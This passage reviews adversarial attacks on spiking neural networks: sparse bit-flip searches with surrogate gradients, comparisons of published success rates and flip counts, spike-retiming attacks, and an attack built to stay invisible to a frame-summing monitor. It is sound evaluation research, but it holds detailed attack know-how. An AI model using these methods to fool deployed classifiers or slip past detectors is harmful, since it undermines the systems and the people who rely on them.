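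After $N$ rounds, the attack has made $10 + 20 + \dots + 10N = 5N(N+1)$ single-flip tests, computed $N$ gradients and checked the network's answer $N$ times. On CIFAR10-DVS, it needed an average of 12.33 rounds. Twelve rounds take 780 tests, while testing every bit once would take 327,680. A graphics processor can run the tests of one round in parallel.

When Lun and colleagues fixed the shortlist length $k$ at 10, the attack succeeded on only 12 percent of recordings, which they attribute to short lists leaving out important bits. The attack had enough rounds, since 500 rounds of 10 flips would allow up to 5,000 flips, but it probably got stuck. If all 10 selected bits fail the test, the array stays the same, so the next round computes the same gradient and selects the same 10 bits again. A longer list adds new bits to test.

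The list does not have to grow if it is long enough from the start. With $k$ fixed at 100, the attack succeeded every time and needed a median of 309.5 flips, against 303 for the growing list. The starting value also matters little. Judging by their average numbers of rounds, lists that grow by 5, 10, 20 or 50 bits per round need at least 820 to 940 tests on average. Their medians range from 285.5 to 341 flips.

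### Flips that work only together

Testing flips one at a time does not show their combined effect. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, a potential of 0 and two silent inputs, each with a weight of 0.6. Adding a spike to either input alone raises the potential to 0.6, so the neuron stays silent and the loss does not change. Adding a spike to both raises the potential to 1.2, and the neuron fires.

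The published test accepts a change of exactly zero, so both flips pass if they are on the same gradient-based shortlist. The attack then adds them together and the neuron fires. A stricter test, with $\Delta L_i < 0$, would reject both. However, the lenient test also accepts flips that have no effect in any combination, and the attack has to remove these later.

The opposite problem can also occur. If each weight were 1.1, either spike would make the neuron fire, so both flips would show the full effect when tested alone. The attack would add both although one is enough.

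### Removing flips by binary search

To remove unneeded flips, the attack sorts all the flips by the size of their recorded effects and tries to undo the weakest first. It uses binary search to find the largest number it can undo in this order while the network still misclassifies the input. The same bisection could shorten the search in continuous-discrete PGD.

In the five-bit example from the earlier sections, the classifier gives the original input a score of 1.0, and the attacker wants a score below 0. Flipping all five bits lowers the score to −1.3. Ordered from weakest to strongest, the flips of bits 5, 4, 2, 3 and 1 lower the score by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The search first undoes the three weakest flips, which raises the score to −0.4, so the attack still succeeds. It then undoes the fourth, which raises the score to 0.1, so it restores that flip. The search thus finds a smallest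 successful set, bits 1 and 3, in two evaluations.

For 780 flips, the search needs at most 10 evaluations, so nearly all the cost of the attack lies in the single-flip tests.

Like bisection over added flips, this search can miss a smaller set of flips in a spiking network, because undoing more flips may make a corrected answer wrong again. Suppose the attack has made eight flips, numbered from weakest to strongest. Flip 6 helps the attack only while flip 3 is in place; without flip 3, it makes a neuron of the correct class fire. Undoing flips 1 and 2 leaves the answer wrong, undoing flip 3 as well corrects it, and undoing flips 1 to 6 makes it wrong again. The search tries undoing the four weakest flips, then two, then three, and stops with six flips in place. Those six still fool the network, because the search keeps only a set it has tested, but flips 7 and 8 alone would have been enough.

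The fixed order is another weakness. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.7. Flips A and B make the same neuron fire, which lowers the lead by 0.5 whether one or both are present, and flip C lowers it by 0.3. With all three flips, the lead is −0.1. The search tries undoing C first because C has the smallest effect. This raises the lead to 0.2, so the search keeps all three flips, although removing either A or B alone would leave the lead at −0.1.

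The same thing can happen with the two inputs of weight 0.6. Their recorded effects are zero, so they are at the bottom of the order with all the useless flips. If the attack needs this pair, the search can't get past it, and every useless flip later in the order stays.

The recorded effects may also be out of date. The attack measures them in different rounds, and a flip from the first round may have a very different effect once hundreds of others have been added. A final pass could try undoing each remaining flip separately. For a typical CIFAR10-DVS recording this would take about 300 more evaluations, which seems reasonable given that the attack has already run about 800 tests.

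### A surrogate gradient fitted to the network

The shortlist depends on the gradient, which depends on the surrogate. An attacker with a copy of the finished network may not know which surrogate the developers used in training, because a neuromorphic device does not store it. Knowing it might not help much, since developers choose it to train the weights and have no reason to make it useful for changing inputs.

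*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) deals with this problem by running each attack with several surrogate gradients until one succeeds. Lun and colleagues instead derive a single surrogate, the potential-dependent surrogate gradient, from the network's membrane potentials, which an attacker can observe by running the network.

The derivation replaces the infinitely small move of an ordinary derivative with larger, random ones. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the potentials and $z$ a random number from the standard normal distribution. The method compares the neuron's output at $u + z\sigma$ with its output at $u - z\sigma$, divides the difference by $2\sigma$ and multiplies it by $z$. This gives $|z|/(2\sigma)$ if the threshold $V$ lies between the two points, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all values of $z$ gives a Gaussian curve:

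$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(u - V)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The derivation assumes that the potentials are normally distributed and that $u$ is close to their mean, so the formula is a reasoned choice rather than an exact result. The attack computes $\sigma$ separately for each channel of a layer, over all time steps. The curve is wide in channels where the potentials vary widely, so neurons far from the threshold still pass a gradient.

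Lun and colleagues also shift the curve. In the penultimate layer of a spiking ResNet-18, most of the gradient came from neurons below the threshold. Moving the peak up by half a standard deviation, which replaces $V$ with $V + 0.5\sigma$, balanced the two sides. Larger shifts improved the attack up to a point, then weakened it.

With $V = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a neuron with a potential of 0.3 has a surrogate gradient of 0.30 before the shift and 0.13 after it. The rectangular window described at the start gave this neuron a gradient of zero. A neuron with a potential of 1.7 is as far above the threshold as the first is below it, and the shift raises its gradient from 0.30 to 0.53.

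Lun and colleagues trained six versions of a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 photographs, each with a different surrogate, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. With their surrogate, the attack fooled the networks on 80 to 85 percent of images, compared with 65 to 73 percent with the best fixed surrogate for each network. The advantage was much smaller with PGD, which at the same limit of 8/255 succeeded on 99.8 percent of images with the surrogate used in training and 100 percent with theirs. At 2/255, a rival method called HART did better on several networks.

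### Results with a limit on flips

Lun and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified recordings from each event dataset, with each recording divided into 10 time bins. The table shows the percentage of recordings on which each attack succeeded with fewer than 200 flips and with fewer than 800. The attacks in the first four rows use the surrogate from training.

| Attack | N-MNIST (200 / 800) | DVS Gesture (200 / 800) | CIFAR10-DVS (200 / 800) |
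|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling attack by Liang and colleagues | 0 / 18 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| Gumbel-softmax attack by Yao and colleagues | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| SpikeFool | 15 / 93 | 3 / 16 | 19 / 70 |
| Sparse dynamic attack | 23 / 93 | 19 / 38 | 34 / 78 |
| Sparse dynamic attack, potential-dependent surrogate | 63 / 99 | 21 / 52 | 38 / 82 |

The paper's main result is the 82 percent on CIFAR10-DVS, achieved by changing 0.24 percent of the pixels, according to the abstract. The 0.24 percent corresponds to the limit of 800 flips, and the typical attack was smaller. Without a limit, the attack fooled the network on all 100 recordings and used a median of 303 flips, or 0.09 percent of the bits. The median was 171 flips on N-MNIST and about 770 on DVS Gesture.

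SpikeFool is the only serious competitor in this table. As Lun and colleagues acknowledge, the sampling and Gumbel-softmax attacks are not specifically designed to keep the number of flips small. SpikeFool's figures depend on its settings, and a stricter sparsity setting might narrow the gap. On N-MNIST, it matched the sparse dynamic attack within 800 flips when both used the training surrogate.

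The new surrogate does not help every attack. With it, SpikeFool's success rate on CIFAR10-DVS within 800 flips fell from 70 to 8 percent. SpikeFool uses the size of the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, so a surrogate with a different scale may disrupt its steps. The sparse dynamic attack uses only the signs and order of the gradients, and then tests its choices. But it also depends on the surrogate, and its success rate on CIFAR10-DVS was only 34 percent with the one from *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*.

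On N-MNIST, the potential-dependent surrogate also reduced the attack's average time per recording from 7.48 to 0.95 seconds. Each gradient takes longer to compute with this surrogate, but the attack needs fewer rounds.

Lun and colleagues then built up the attack one component at a time on CIFAR10-DVS. Success again means fewer than 800 flips.

| Version | Success rate (%) | Median flips |
|---|---|---|
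| Largest gradients only | 69 | 450 |
| With the Carlini–Wagner loss | 72 | 450 |
| With single-flip tests as well | 75 | 389.5 |
| With removal of flips as well | 78 | 351.5 |
| With the potential-dependent surrogate as well | 82 | 303 |

Flipping the bits with the largest gradients, without any tests or removal, was already about as good as SpikeFool, which had a success rate of 70 percent and a median of 491 flips. With each further component, the attack succeeded on only three or four more recordings out of 100, so the success rates are weak evidence that any one of them helps. The effect on the number of flips is clearer. The single-flip tests reduced the median by 13 percent but required several hundred evaluations, while the removal step reduced it by another 10 percent and required only about 10 evaluations.

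Yu and colleagues later compared their own attack, which only moves spikes in time, with the sparse dynamic attack and SpikeFool. Under equal budgets, their attack was competitive and often stronger on DVS Gesture and N-MNIST. But moving a spike can flip two bits, so if the other attacks were limited to the same number of single flips, the timing attack could change up to twice as many bits.

### Time bins and leak

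The 82 percent figure also depends heavily on the number of time bins. The table shows how the sparse dynamic attack performed on CIFAR10-DVS when Lun and colleagues used 5, 10 or 20 bins.

| Time bins | Success under 800 flips (%) | Success without a limit (%) | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 86.5 |
| 10 | 82 | 100 | 303 |
| 20 | 13 | 89 | 2,570 |

When the number of bins rises from 5 to 20, the array becomes 4 times as large but the median number of flips becomes 30 times as large, even though the median leaves out failed attacks. Lun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the larger input, but that does not explain such a steep rise. An $L_0$ size measured with one number of bins is a poor guide to the size with another, even on the same recordings.

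The median number of flips also depended on leak. It was 402 in networks whose neurons kept only a quarter of their potential from one step to the next, and 105.5 in networks without leak. This difference fits the explanation given for SpikeFool's early spikes.

In one CIFAR10-DVS example, the attack changed the network's classification from ship to aeroplane with 161 flips, all in the first two of the 10 bins. Lun and colleagues suggest that the network bases its answer mainly on those two bins. A separate limit on the flips in each bin would prevent this concentration, which a limit on the total number allows.

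### Attacking the spikes of a random encoder

The sparse encoding attack makes at most $k$ flips per time step. Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025) use it in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding* on networks that classify ordinary images through a random encoder. The attack flips the encoder's spikes and leaves the image unchanged.

The attack computes the gradient $g$ of the ordinary classification loss once. To raise the loss, it then flips the $k$ bits at each time step with the largest positive values of $(1 - 2z_i)\,g_i$, where $z$ is the array of spikes. For example, if two bits are both 1 and have gradients of −0.5 and 1, the attack with $k = 1$ flips the first bit to 0. The second has the larger gradient, but it would have to rise above 1 to increase the loss. Mukhoty and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal when the loss is linear. The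 attack doesn't test flips individually or remove any afterwards, so it needs only one forward and one backward pass.

The table compares this attack with attacks on the image itself, giving percent accuracy for networks with four time steps and ordinary training. The image attacks have a perturbation limit of 8/255, and PGD takes eight steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
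|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 | 85.7 | 50.6 | 71.2 |
| Fast gradient sign method on the image | 44.8 | 44.1 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| PGD on the image | 38.9 | 38.8 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Sparse encoding attack, 10 flips per step | 44.3 | 37.8 | 25.8 | 67.1 |
| Sparse encoding attack, 20 flips per step | 28.7 | 21.5 | 16.4 | 64.6 |

Ten flips per step on CIFAR-10 change 0.33 percent of the 3,072 bits in each step, for a total of 40 bits across all steps. Two flips per step lowered accuracy to 69.6 percent, and 64 lowered it to 11.6 percent, close to guessing. The attack did little on ImageNet-100 because 10 flips make up less than 0.01 percent of the 150,528 bits in each step.

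Mukhoty and colleagues chose 10 flips as the equivalent of an 8/255 change to a CIFAR-10 image. They calculated that independent encodings of the original and the attacked image would differ, on average, by about 10 more bits than two independent encodings of the same image. But brightening one dark pixel and darkening another can cancel out in this calculation. If the encoder used the same random numbers for both images, an 8/255 change to every value would flip up to 96 bits per step. By that measure, the sparse encoding attack has a much smaller budget than the image attacks, although it can choose exactly which bits to flip.

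The attacker also needs access to the spikes after the encoder has drawn them, and has to compute the flips for that particular draw. Averaging the network's output over 10 draws weakened the attack somewhat, even though the attacker could alter every draw. CIFAR-10 accuracy at 10 flips per step rose from 44.3 to 50.5 percent. Averaging made PGD on the image stronger, reducing accuracy from 38.9 to 33.3 percent.

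The sparse encoding attack does not apply to the input of a directly encoded network, because that input consists of brightness values and has no bits to flip. Mukhoty and colleagues do not attack such networks here and say only that these networks have no robustness without adversarial training. This is consistent with the 0.1 percent accuracy under PGD in the group's earlier experiment.

The attack was also tested on signed encoding, which subtracts the average image first and represents negative values by spikes of −1. This encoding raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 82.1 percent, but the attack reduced it to 39.6 percent at 10 flips per step. Adversarial training with the sparse encoding attack then seemed to solve the problem, raising accuracy under the same attack to 80.2 percent.

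That result is hard to accept as robustness, because the trained network classified only 79.1 percent of unaltered images correctly, and an attack that raises accuracy is not finding the network's weaknesses. The increase was larger on SVHN, from 84.0 percent without the attack to 92.3 percent under it. One likely explanation is that the network learns to recognise the correct label from the pattern of flips, which the attack computes from that label. PGD on the image still reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 51.9 percent. A search that tests flips on the network, as the sparse dynamic attack does, would be a better check of this defence.

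## Comparing success, number of flips and cost

Published results for these attacks are hard to compare because researchers used different networks, recordings and array sizes, and counted changes in different ways. On event data, the closest to a fair comparison is by Büchel and colleagues, who ran five attacks on the same two networks, one for N-MNIST and one for DVS Gesture.

### Five attacks on the same two networks

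Four of the five attacks are SpikeFool, the two versions of PGD and the sampling attack by Liang and colleagues. The fifth is the Sparse Attack from *DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio and colleagues, 2021), which repeatedly changes the input along the gradient of the loss, without rounding the result or keeping it between 0 and 1. The paper also describes gradient-free attacks that add events along the border of the picture, in its corners or at two pixels at a time. Büchel and colleagues left these out because they scale badly or need far more events.

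The table gives medians per recording. SpikeFool's sparsity setting λ is 2 on N-MNIST, and its minimum step η is 0.1 on DVS Gesture.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate (%) | Time (s) | Queries | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, η = 0.2 | 99.53 | 24.87 | 45 | 256 |
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, η = 0.5 | 99.88 | 12.00 | 27 | 272 |
| N-MNIST | Liang and colleagues | 100.00 | 0.69 | 2 | 865 |
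| N-MNIST | Marchisio and colleagues | 74.41 | 0.64 | 3 | 32,300 |
| N-MNIST | Probabilistic PGD | 100.00 | 88.99 | 1,091 | 839 |
| N-MNIST | Continuous-discrete PGD | 48.63 | 72.56 | 1,052 | undefined |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, λ = 1 | 97.61 | 2.85 | 17 | 116 |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, λ = 2 | 99.87 | 2.40 | 11 | 200 |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, λ = 3 | 100.00 | 2.56 | 11 | 311 |
| DVS Gesture | Liang and colleagues | 99.77 | 0.53 | 9 | 1,346 |
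| DVS Gesture | Marchisio and colleagues | 92.44 | 0.14 | 2 | 227,343 |
| DVS Gesture | Probabilistic PGD | 99.22 | 16.80 | 555 | 303 |
| DVS Gesture | Continuous-discrete PGD | 88.30 | 16.68 | 747 | 695 |

The PGD figures come from a separate run, in which SpikeFool with η = 0.2 took 30.22 seconds on N-MNIST instead of 24.87. SpikeFool's flip count hardly changed, so the times are less reliable than the counts.

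Liang and colleagues' sampling attack and SpikeFool both succeed almost every time. On N-MNIST, the sampling attack is 36 times as fast but flips 3.4 times as many bits. Generating 10,000 adversarial recordings to train a network would take about 2 hours with the sampling attack and 69 hours with SpikeFool. SpikeFool is better suited to finding how few flips can fool the network. On gestures, SpikeFool takes only about five times as long as the sampling attack, and with λ = 1 it needs less than a tenth of the flips.

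Probabilistic PGD is a poor choice on N-MNIST, where it is the slowest attack and flips about as many bits as the sampling attack. On the gesture data it needs 303 flips, about the same as SpikeFool with λ = 3, but takes more than six times as long.

The number of queries is a poor measure of computation time here. On N-MNIST, SpikeFool takes more than 0.5 seconds per query and continuous-discrete PGD takes about 0.07 seconds. Most of the PGD attack's queries are single evaluations in its search over flips, while SpikeFool needs a gradient for every class to find the nearest boundary.

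Marchisio and colleagues did not report the size of their perturbations. In this test, the Sparse Attack changed 23 percent of the bits in an N-MNIST array and 35 percent in a gesture array. A gesture slice contains roughly 10,000 events, so the attack made more than 20 changes per event. Büchel and colleagues attribute the large number of changes to the attack's lack of bounds and rounding. Without rounding, a change of 0.01 to one entry may also count as much as a whole flip.

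### Reimplementations and medians

Büchel and colleagues used their own implementations of both rival attacks, following published code where it existed. They had an interest in SpikeFool doing well, and their version of the sampling attack may have behaved differently from the original. Their version flipped 865 bits in two queries, or more than 400 per query, whereas the gradient-to-spike converter selected only about 40 bits per step in Liang and colleagues' own N-MNIST experiments. This difference need not be a mistake, because the later test used an array four times as large and a different surrogate gradient. A version tuned to flip fewer bits per step might have taken longer but flipped fewer bits overall.

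Lun and colleagues' results support the ranking, although they were also comparing their own attack with others. Within 800 flips, the sampling attack succeeded on 18 percent of their N-MNIST recordings and SpikeFool on 93 percent.

On gestures, however, the two studies' results for SpikeFool differ. Its median was between 116 and 311 flips in the table above, but in Lun and colleagues' test it succeeded on only 16 percent of recordings within 800 flips. Differences between the recordings probably explain much of this gap. Büchel and colleagues used 200-millisecond slices, while Lun and colleagues used arrays of 10 bins at 128 × 128 pixels, the same format that Yu and colleagues use. According to Yu and colleagues, 4,000 spikes are 2.45 percent of such a gesture recording, which implies a total of about 163,000. An attacker will usually need more flips to outweigh 16 times as much evidence.

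Medians can also differ in how they count failures. Büchel and colleagues leave the median for continuous-discrete PGD on N-MNIST undefined because the attack failed on more than half of the recordings, so they seem to rank a failure above any finite number of flips. Lun and colleagues take the median of the successes alone. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 recordings, the median is roughly the 50th-smallest perturbation by the first method and roughly the 30th-smallest by the second. An attack that fails on difficult recordings therefore looks sparser by the second method.

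### A claim to beat every earlier attack

Raptis and Stratigopoulos state that their attack, which optimises the probability of flipping each bit, outperforms all earlier gradient attacks on spiking data in success rate, perturbation size and time. They copied the results for the earlier attacks from the study by Büchel and colleagues, converting the flips to percentages of the array and the times to seconds per time bin.

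Both conversions give lower figures when the bins are shorter. Cutting a recording into bins a tenth as long makes the array ten times as large, so the same number of flips gives a tenth of the percentage, and the same total time gives a tenth of the time per bin. Raptis and Stratigopoulos used bins of 1 millisecond, while the earlier study used 5 milliseconds for N-MNIST and 10 for gestures.

The next table undoes the conversions. The flips for the newer attack are its published average percentage multiplied by the size of the array.

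| Dataset | Attack | Bits in array | Flips | Share of bits (%) | Time per recording (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool, η = 0.2 | 138,720 | 256 (median) | 0.185 | 24.87 |
| N-MNIST | Raptis and Stratigopoulos | 693,600 | 212 (mean) | 0.0305 | 2.28 |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, λ = 1 | 655,360 | 116 (median) | 0.018 | 2.85 |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, λ = 2 | 655,360 | 200 (median) | 0.031 | 2.40 |
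| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, λ = 3 | 655,360 | 311 (median) | 0.047 | 2.56 |
| DVS Gesture | Raptis and Stratigopoulos | 47,513,600 | 855 (mean) | 0.0018 | 2.47 |

On N-MNIST, the newer attack needs slightly fewer flips than SpikeFool, with a mean of 212 against a median of 256. A few very large perturbations can raise a mean well above the median, so this comparison may understate the difference. But Büchel and colleagues also give averages for SpikeFool with η = 0.5, which come to about 222 flips and would make the two attacks nearly equal.

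On DVS Gesture, the newer attack flips three to seven times as many bits as SpikeFool. If the published percentage leaves out polarity, as the paper's formula seems to, the average drops to about 430 flips, which is still more than any of SpikeFool's medians in the table.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also use the wrong size for SpikeFool's gesture arrays in their published comparison. They list 145 time bins, but the original study used 20 bins for each 200-millisecond slice. They probably got 145 by dividing the length of their own recordings, 1.45 seconds, by the original study's bin width of 10 milliseconds. This gives SpikeFool's array 4,751,360 bits instead of 655,360, so its perturbations look about seven times smaller as a percentage of the array than they were. Correcting the error makes the newer attack look better by percentage, because its 855 flips are then a tenth as large a share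 of its array as SpikeFool's 116 flips are of SpikeFool's array.

Comparing total flips is also unfair to the newer attack, because its gesture recordings were seven times as long. Per second of recording, it made about 590 flips, while SpikeFool made 580 with λ = 1, 1,000 with λ = 2 and about 1,560 with λ = 3. The share of events changed would be a better measure, but Raptis and Stratigopoulos do not report how many events their recordings contain.

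The claim about time does not hold for the sampling attack, which took 0.69 seconds per recording on N-MNIST and 0.53 on gestures. The newer attack is much faster than SpikeFool on N-MNIST and about as fast on gestures, although its gesture recordings were longer. Its times may leave out some of the work, because the shortest time on N-MNIST, 0.012 seconds, is less than the average duration of one iteration. The clock probably stopped when the attack found its best array rather than at the end of the run.

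The success rates are nearly equal. The newer attack succeeded on every recording, as did the sampling attack on N-MNIST and SpikeFool with λ = 3 on gestures. Raptis and Stratigopoulos suggest that the earlier rates are optimistic because they come from only 1,000 recordings. A small sample makes a rate less precise, but doesn't inflate it unless someone chose easy recordings. With 1,000 recordings and a success rate above 99 percent, the uncertainty is about half a percentage point.

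The networks differ as well. On N-MNIST, the earlier network classified 85 percent of recordings correctly and the newer one 98 percent. On gestures, the accuracies were 84 and 86 percent. Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked training as well as test recordings, so their network had already trained on most of the 69,369 N-MNIST recordings they used.

Such differences can matter more than the choice of attack. Yu and colleagues allowed their timing attack to move 200 spikes in each N-MNIST recording. It succeeded on 13.0 percent of recordings with one network and 78.9 percent with another, though both networks classified more than 99 percent of unaltered recordings correctly. The newer attack is effective with few flips on the networks it was tested on, but ranking it against SpikeFool would require running both attacks on the same networks and arrays.

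### When an attack fails

A failed attack doesn't show that a network is robust. On N-MNIST, SpikeFool fooled the network on 99.76 percent of recordings, while continuous-discrete PGD fooled it on 48.63 percent in the same run. An evaluation with continuous-discrete PGD alone would suggest that the network resists attack on about half of the recordings, although nearly all of them are vulnerable.

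An attack's success rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of recordings that an attacker could change to fool the network. Running several attacks and counting a recording as vulnerable if any of them succeeds can raise this limit. Suppose one attack fools the network on 60 of 100 recordings and another on 50. Together they fool it on between 60 and 100 recordings, depending on how much they overlap, so reporting only the better attack's 60 percent could greatly understate the network's vulnerability.

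SpikeFool has no limit on flips, so its success rate may not reflect an improvement in the network. The table gives the figures from Büchel and colleagues' adversarial training experiment.

| Robustness weight | Accuracy on unaltered gestures (%) | Success rate (%) | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.23 | 98.19 | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.36 | 98.78 | 511 |
| 0.05 | 75.27 | 97.65 | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.16 | 95.46 | 1,316 |

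With a weight of 0.05, the median number of flips more than tripled, while the success rate fell by half a percentage point. But these results come only from SpikeFool, and training may have made the network harder to fool with that attack in particular. If another attack still succeeded with about 400 flips, the apparent gain would disappear.

Fooling the untrained network in this table took a median of 438 flips, more than any SpikeFool median for gestures in the main comparison. The network's accuracy was also about 5 percentage points lower. So ordinary variation between networks can be as large as the differences between published attacks.

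### Surrogates and the number of steps

Gradient attacks on spiking networks can also fail because the surrogate gradient is badly chosen. *Attacking the Spike* tested this on photographs with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that reduces its step size when progress stalls. The paper changed only the attacker's surrogate and kept the network's forward computation the same. The table shows success rates at a limit of about 8/255.

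| Network and training | Best surrogate | Success (%) | Worst surrogate | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, ordinary | Arctangent | 94.6 | Fast sigmoid | 17.4 |
| SEW ResNet-18, ImageNet, ordinary | Arctangent or piecewise exponential | 100.0 | Rectangle | 94.8 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100, HIRE | Piecewise linear | 95.9 | Piecewise exponential | 26.2 |
| SEW ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, adversarial training with generated images | Rectangle | 56.0 | Fast sigmoid | 34.1 |

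(The paper's text gives 64.6 percent for the arctangent on VGG-16, but its table gives 94.6, which fits the results at smaller limits.)

HIRE is a defence that adds noise to the input during training. The attack on the CIFAR-100 network succeeded on 68.0 percent of images with the surrogate from HIRE's own training method, but on 96 percent with the piecewise linear surrogate. HIRE's developers could easily have overestimated the defence by testing it only with its own surrogate. The network trained on generated images kept some resistance whichever surrogate the attack used, which is better evidence of a real effect, although its accuracy on unaltered images was only 66.8 percent.

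An evaluation has to try several surrogates because the best for one network can be among the worst for another. The piecewise exponential, for example, was among the best on ImageNet but succeeded on only 19.6 percent of images against the ordinary VGG-16.

The attack also has to run for long enough. Wang and colleagues compared surrogates on adversarially trained networks, using 100 steps instead of the 10 common in earlier work. The table shows success rates with SA-PGD, their version of PGD, which uses momentum and adapts the step size for every input value. Lun and colleagues fit the PDSG surrogate to the network's potentials, while HART combines firing rates with timing. Wang and colleagues adjust their adaptive surrogate during the attack.

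| Network | Training surrogate (%) | PDSG (%) | HART (%) | Adaptive surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leaky neurons | 75.1 | 68.8 | 79.5 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-10, parallel spiking neurons | 78.6 | 69.3 | 43.4 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10, leaky neurons, random encoder | 60.6 | 57.1 | 63.6 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, leaky neurons | 35.4 | 33.1 | 34.8 | 49.1 |

PDSG does worse than the training surrogate in every row, although Lun and colleagues had found it better. Wang and colleagues think the loss may rise quickly in the first few steps with PDSG and then level off, which would make PDSG look stronger in a 10-step test. A ranking from a short attack may not hold for a long one. With the adaptive surrogate, success still rose slightly after 1,000 steps. Lun and colleagues also attacked networks without adversarial training, and that difference may explain part of the reversal.

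The parallel spiking neuron, which has no reset, is the clearest example of what Wang and colleagues call false robustness. The network seemed to resist the attack on 21 percent of images with the training surrogate, but on only 1.4 percent with the adaptive surrogate. With HART, which was designed for a different kind of neuron, the figure was 57 percent.

Someone testing a defence could get much of the improvement without an adaptive method, by trying different fixed widths for the surrogate. On the CIFAR-10 network with leaky neurons, Wang and colleagues raised the success rate from 75.1 to 84.0 percent by searching for the best fixed width of an arctangent surrogate. Adapting the width for each neuron and time step raised it to 88.4 percent, so the fixed width gave about two thirds of the gain.

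These tests use an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, even on CIFAR10-DVS, although an event camera cannot record 3 percent of an event. They measure how good the gradients are, and the 49.1 percent figure doesn't show how many flips the attack would need. A better surrogate should also help an attack choose flips, but this doesn't always happen, as SpikeFool collapsed with PDSG in Lun and colleagues' test.

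### Moving spikes instead of adding them

The flip count weights all changes equally, but some are easier to notice than others. Adding 200 spikes increases the total number of spikes in a recording, while moving 200 spikes to other times leaves the spike count at every pixel unchanged.

In the timing attack by Yu and colleagues, every spike $i$ moves by $\delta_i$ time bins, where 0 means that it stays. Two spikes at the same pixel and polarity may not share a bin. The attacker can face three kinds of limit:

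$$\max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \text{the number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \ne 0.$$

If three spikes move by 1, 1 and 4 bins, the largest shift is 4 bins, the total delay is 6 bins and the number of moved spikes is 3. These moves flip up to six entries in the array.

The attack gives each spike a probability for each bin it could move to. It makes the moves in order of probability, skipping any into an occupied bin, until it reaches the limit. The network receives the resulting valid array, but the attack computes the gradient from a blurred version in which each spike is spread over the bins according to its probabilities. This is a straight-through estimator for moves instead of flips. Penalties discourage overfull bins and moves beyond the limit. When Yu and colleagues gave the network the blurred array instead during the search, success on gestures fell from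 98.5 to 84.3 percent, with the total delay limited to 8,000.

The table shows success rates with a limit on the number of moved spikes. Each range covers three network architectures.

| Dataset | Moved spikes | Share of all spikes (%) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 200 | 7.1 | 13.0–78.9 |
| N-MNIST | 400 | 14.2 | 98.5–100 |
| DVS Gesture | 1,000 | 0.6 | 27.7–55.8 |
| DVS Gesture | 4,000 | 2.45 | 98.5–99.2 |
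| CIFAR10-DVS | 1,000 | 1.0 | 25.0–52.0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 4,000 | 3.84 | 73.0–100 |

Yu and colleagues describe all of these limits as stealthy. That seems reasonable for gestures, but less so for N-MNIST, where the attack moves one spike in seven.

When any number of spikes could move, but each by at most one bin, the attack succeeded on at least 92 percent of recordings in each of the three datasets. Yu and colleagues argue that such shifts resemble the natural timing errors of an event camera. This is doubtful because the bins are long. Ten equal bins in a 300-millisecond N-MNIST recording last 30 milliseconds each, while the sensor records time in microseconds. An event close to the edge of a bin could change bins with a tiny shift, but most events would have to move by many milliseconds.

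Capping the counts at 1 makes the attack easier. Moving 4,000 spikes fooled one network, VGGSNN, on 98.9 percent of gesture recordings with binary arrays and 67.4 percent with whole-number counts. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network trained on binary arrays relies on whether a bin contains any spikes, so moving a single spike can switch a feature on or off.

Adversarial training gave little protection and made VGGSNN less accurate on unaltered gestures. The network classified 95 percent of them correctly after ordinary training, but between 23 and 48 percent after training on retimed recordings. The version that reached 48 percent was trained against a total delay of up to 8,000 bins. Under that attack, its accuracy was 6 percent, below the 9 percent expected from guessing among 11 classes.

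### Who can see the change

Whether anyone notices a timing attack depends on how they view the recording. A person usually watches events summed into video frames, and a monitoring program may also receive only these frames. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that leaves these sums unchanged.

Suppose a monitor adds up the events at each pixel in windows of eight bins, while the attacked network receives every bin separately. If a pixel has events in bins 1 and 2 and the attacker moves the second event to bin 7, the window still contains two events, so no detector that uses only these sums can tell the two recordings apart. With $S$ bins per window, a fraction $(S-1)/S$ of the array's dimensions is invisible to the monitor, or 87.5 percent for eight bins.

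The attack, called Null, makes only such moves. If $g_s$ is the gradient of the loss at bin $s$, moving an event from bin $s$ to bin $s'$ raises the loss by about $g_{s'} - g_s$. Null makes the moves with the largest gains and recomputes the gradient from time to time.

On DVS Gesture, with up to 10 percent of the events moved, Null fooled a convolutional spiking network on 82 percent of recordings, a SEW-ResNet on 34 percent, and a non-spiking recurrent network on 99 percent. The figure for the convolutional network is approximate, because it varies between 75 and 93 percent across the paper's experiments. Random moves fooled the SEW-ResNet on less than 1 percent of recordings and the recurrent network on about 2 percent, so these networks do not simply fail on any retimed recording. A separate search based on PGD, restricted to the same invisible moves, did slightly better than Null on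 the convolutional network, at 84.5 percent.

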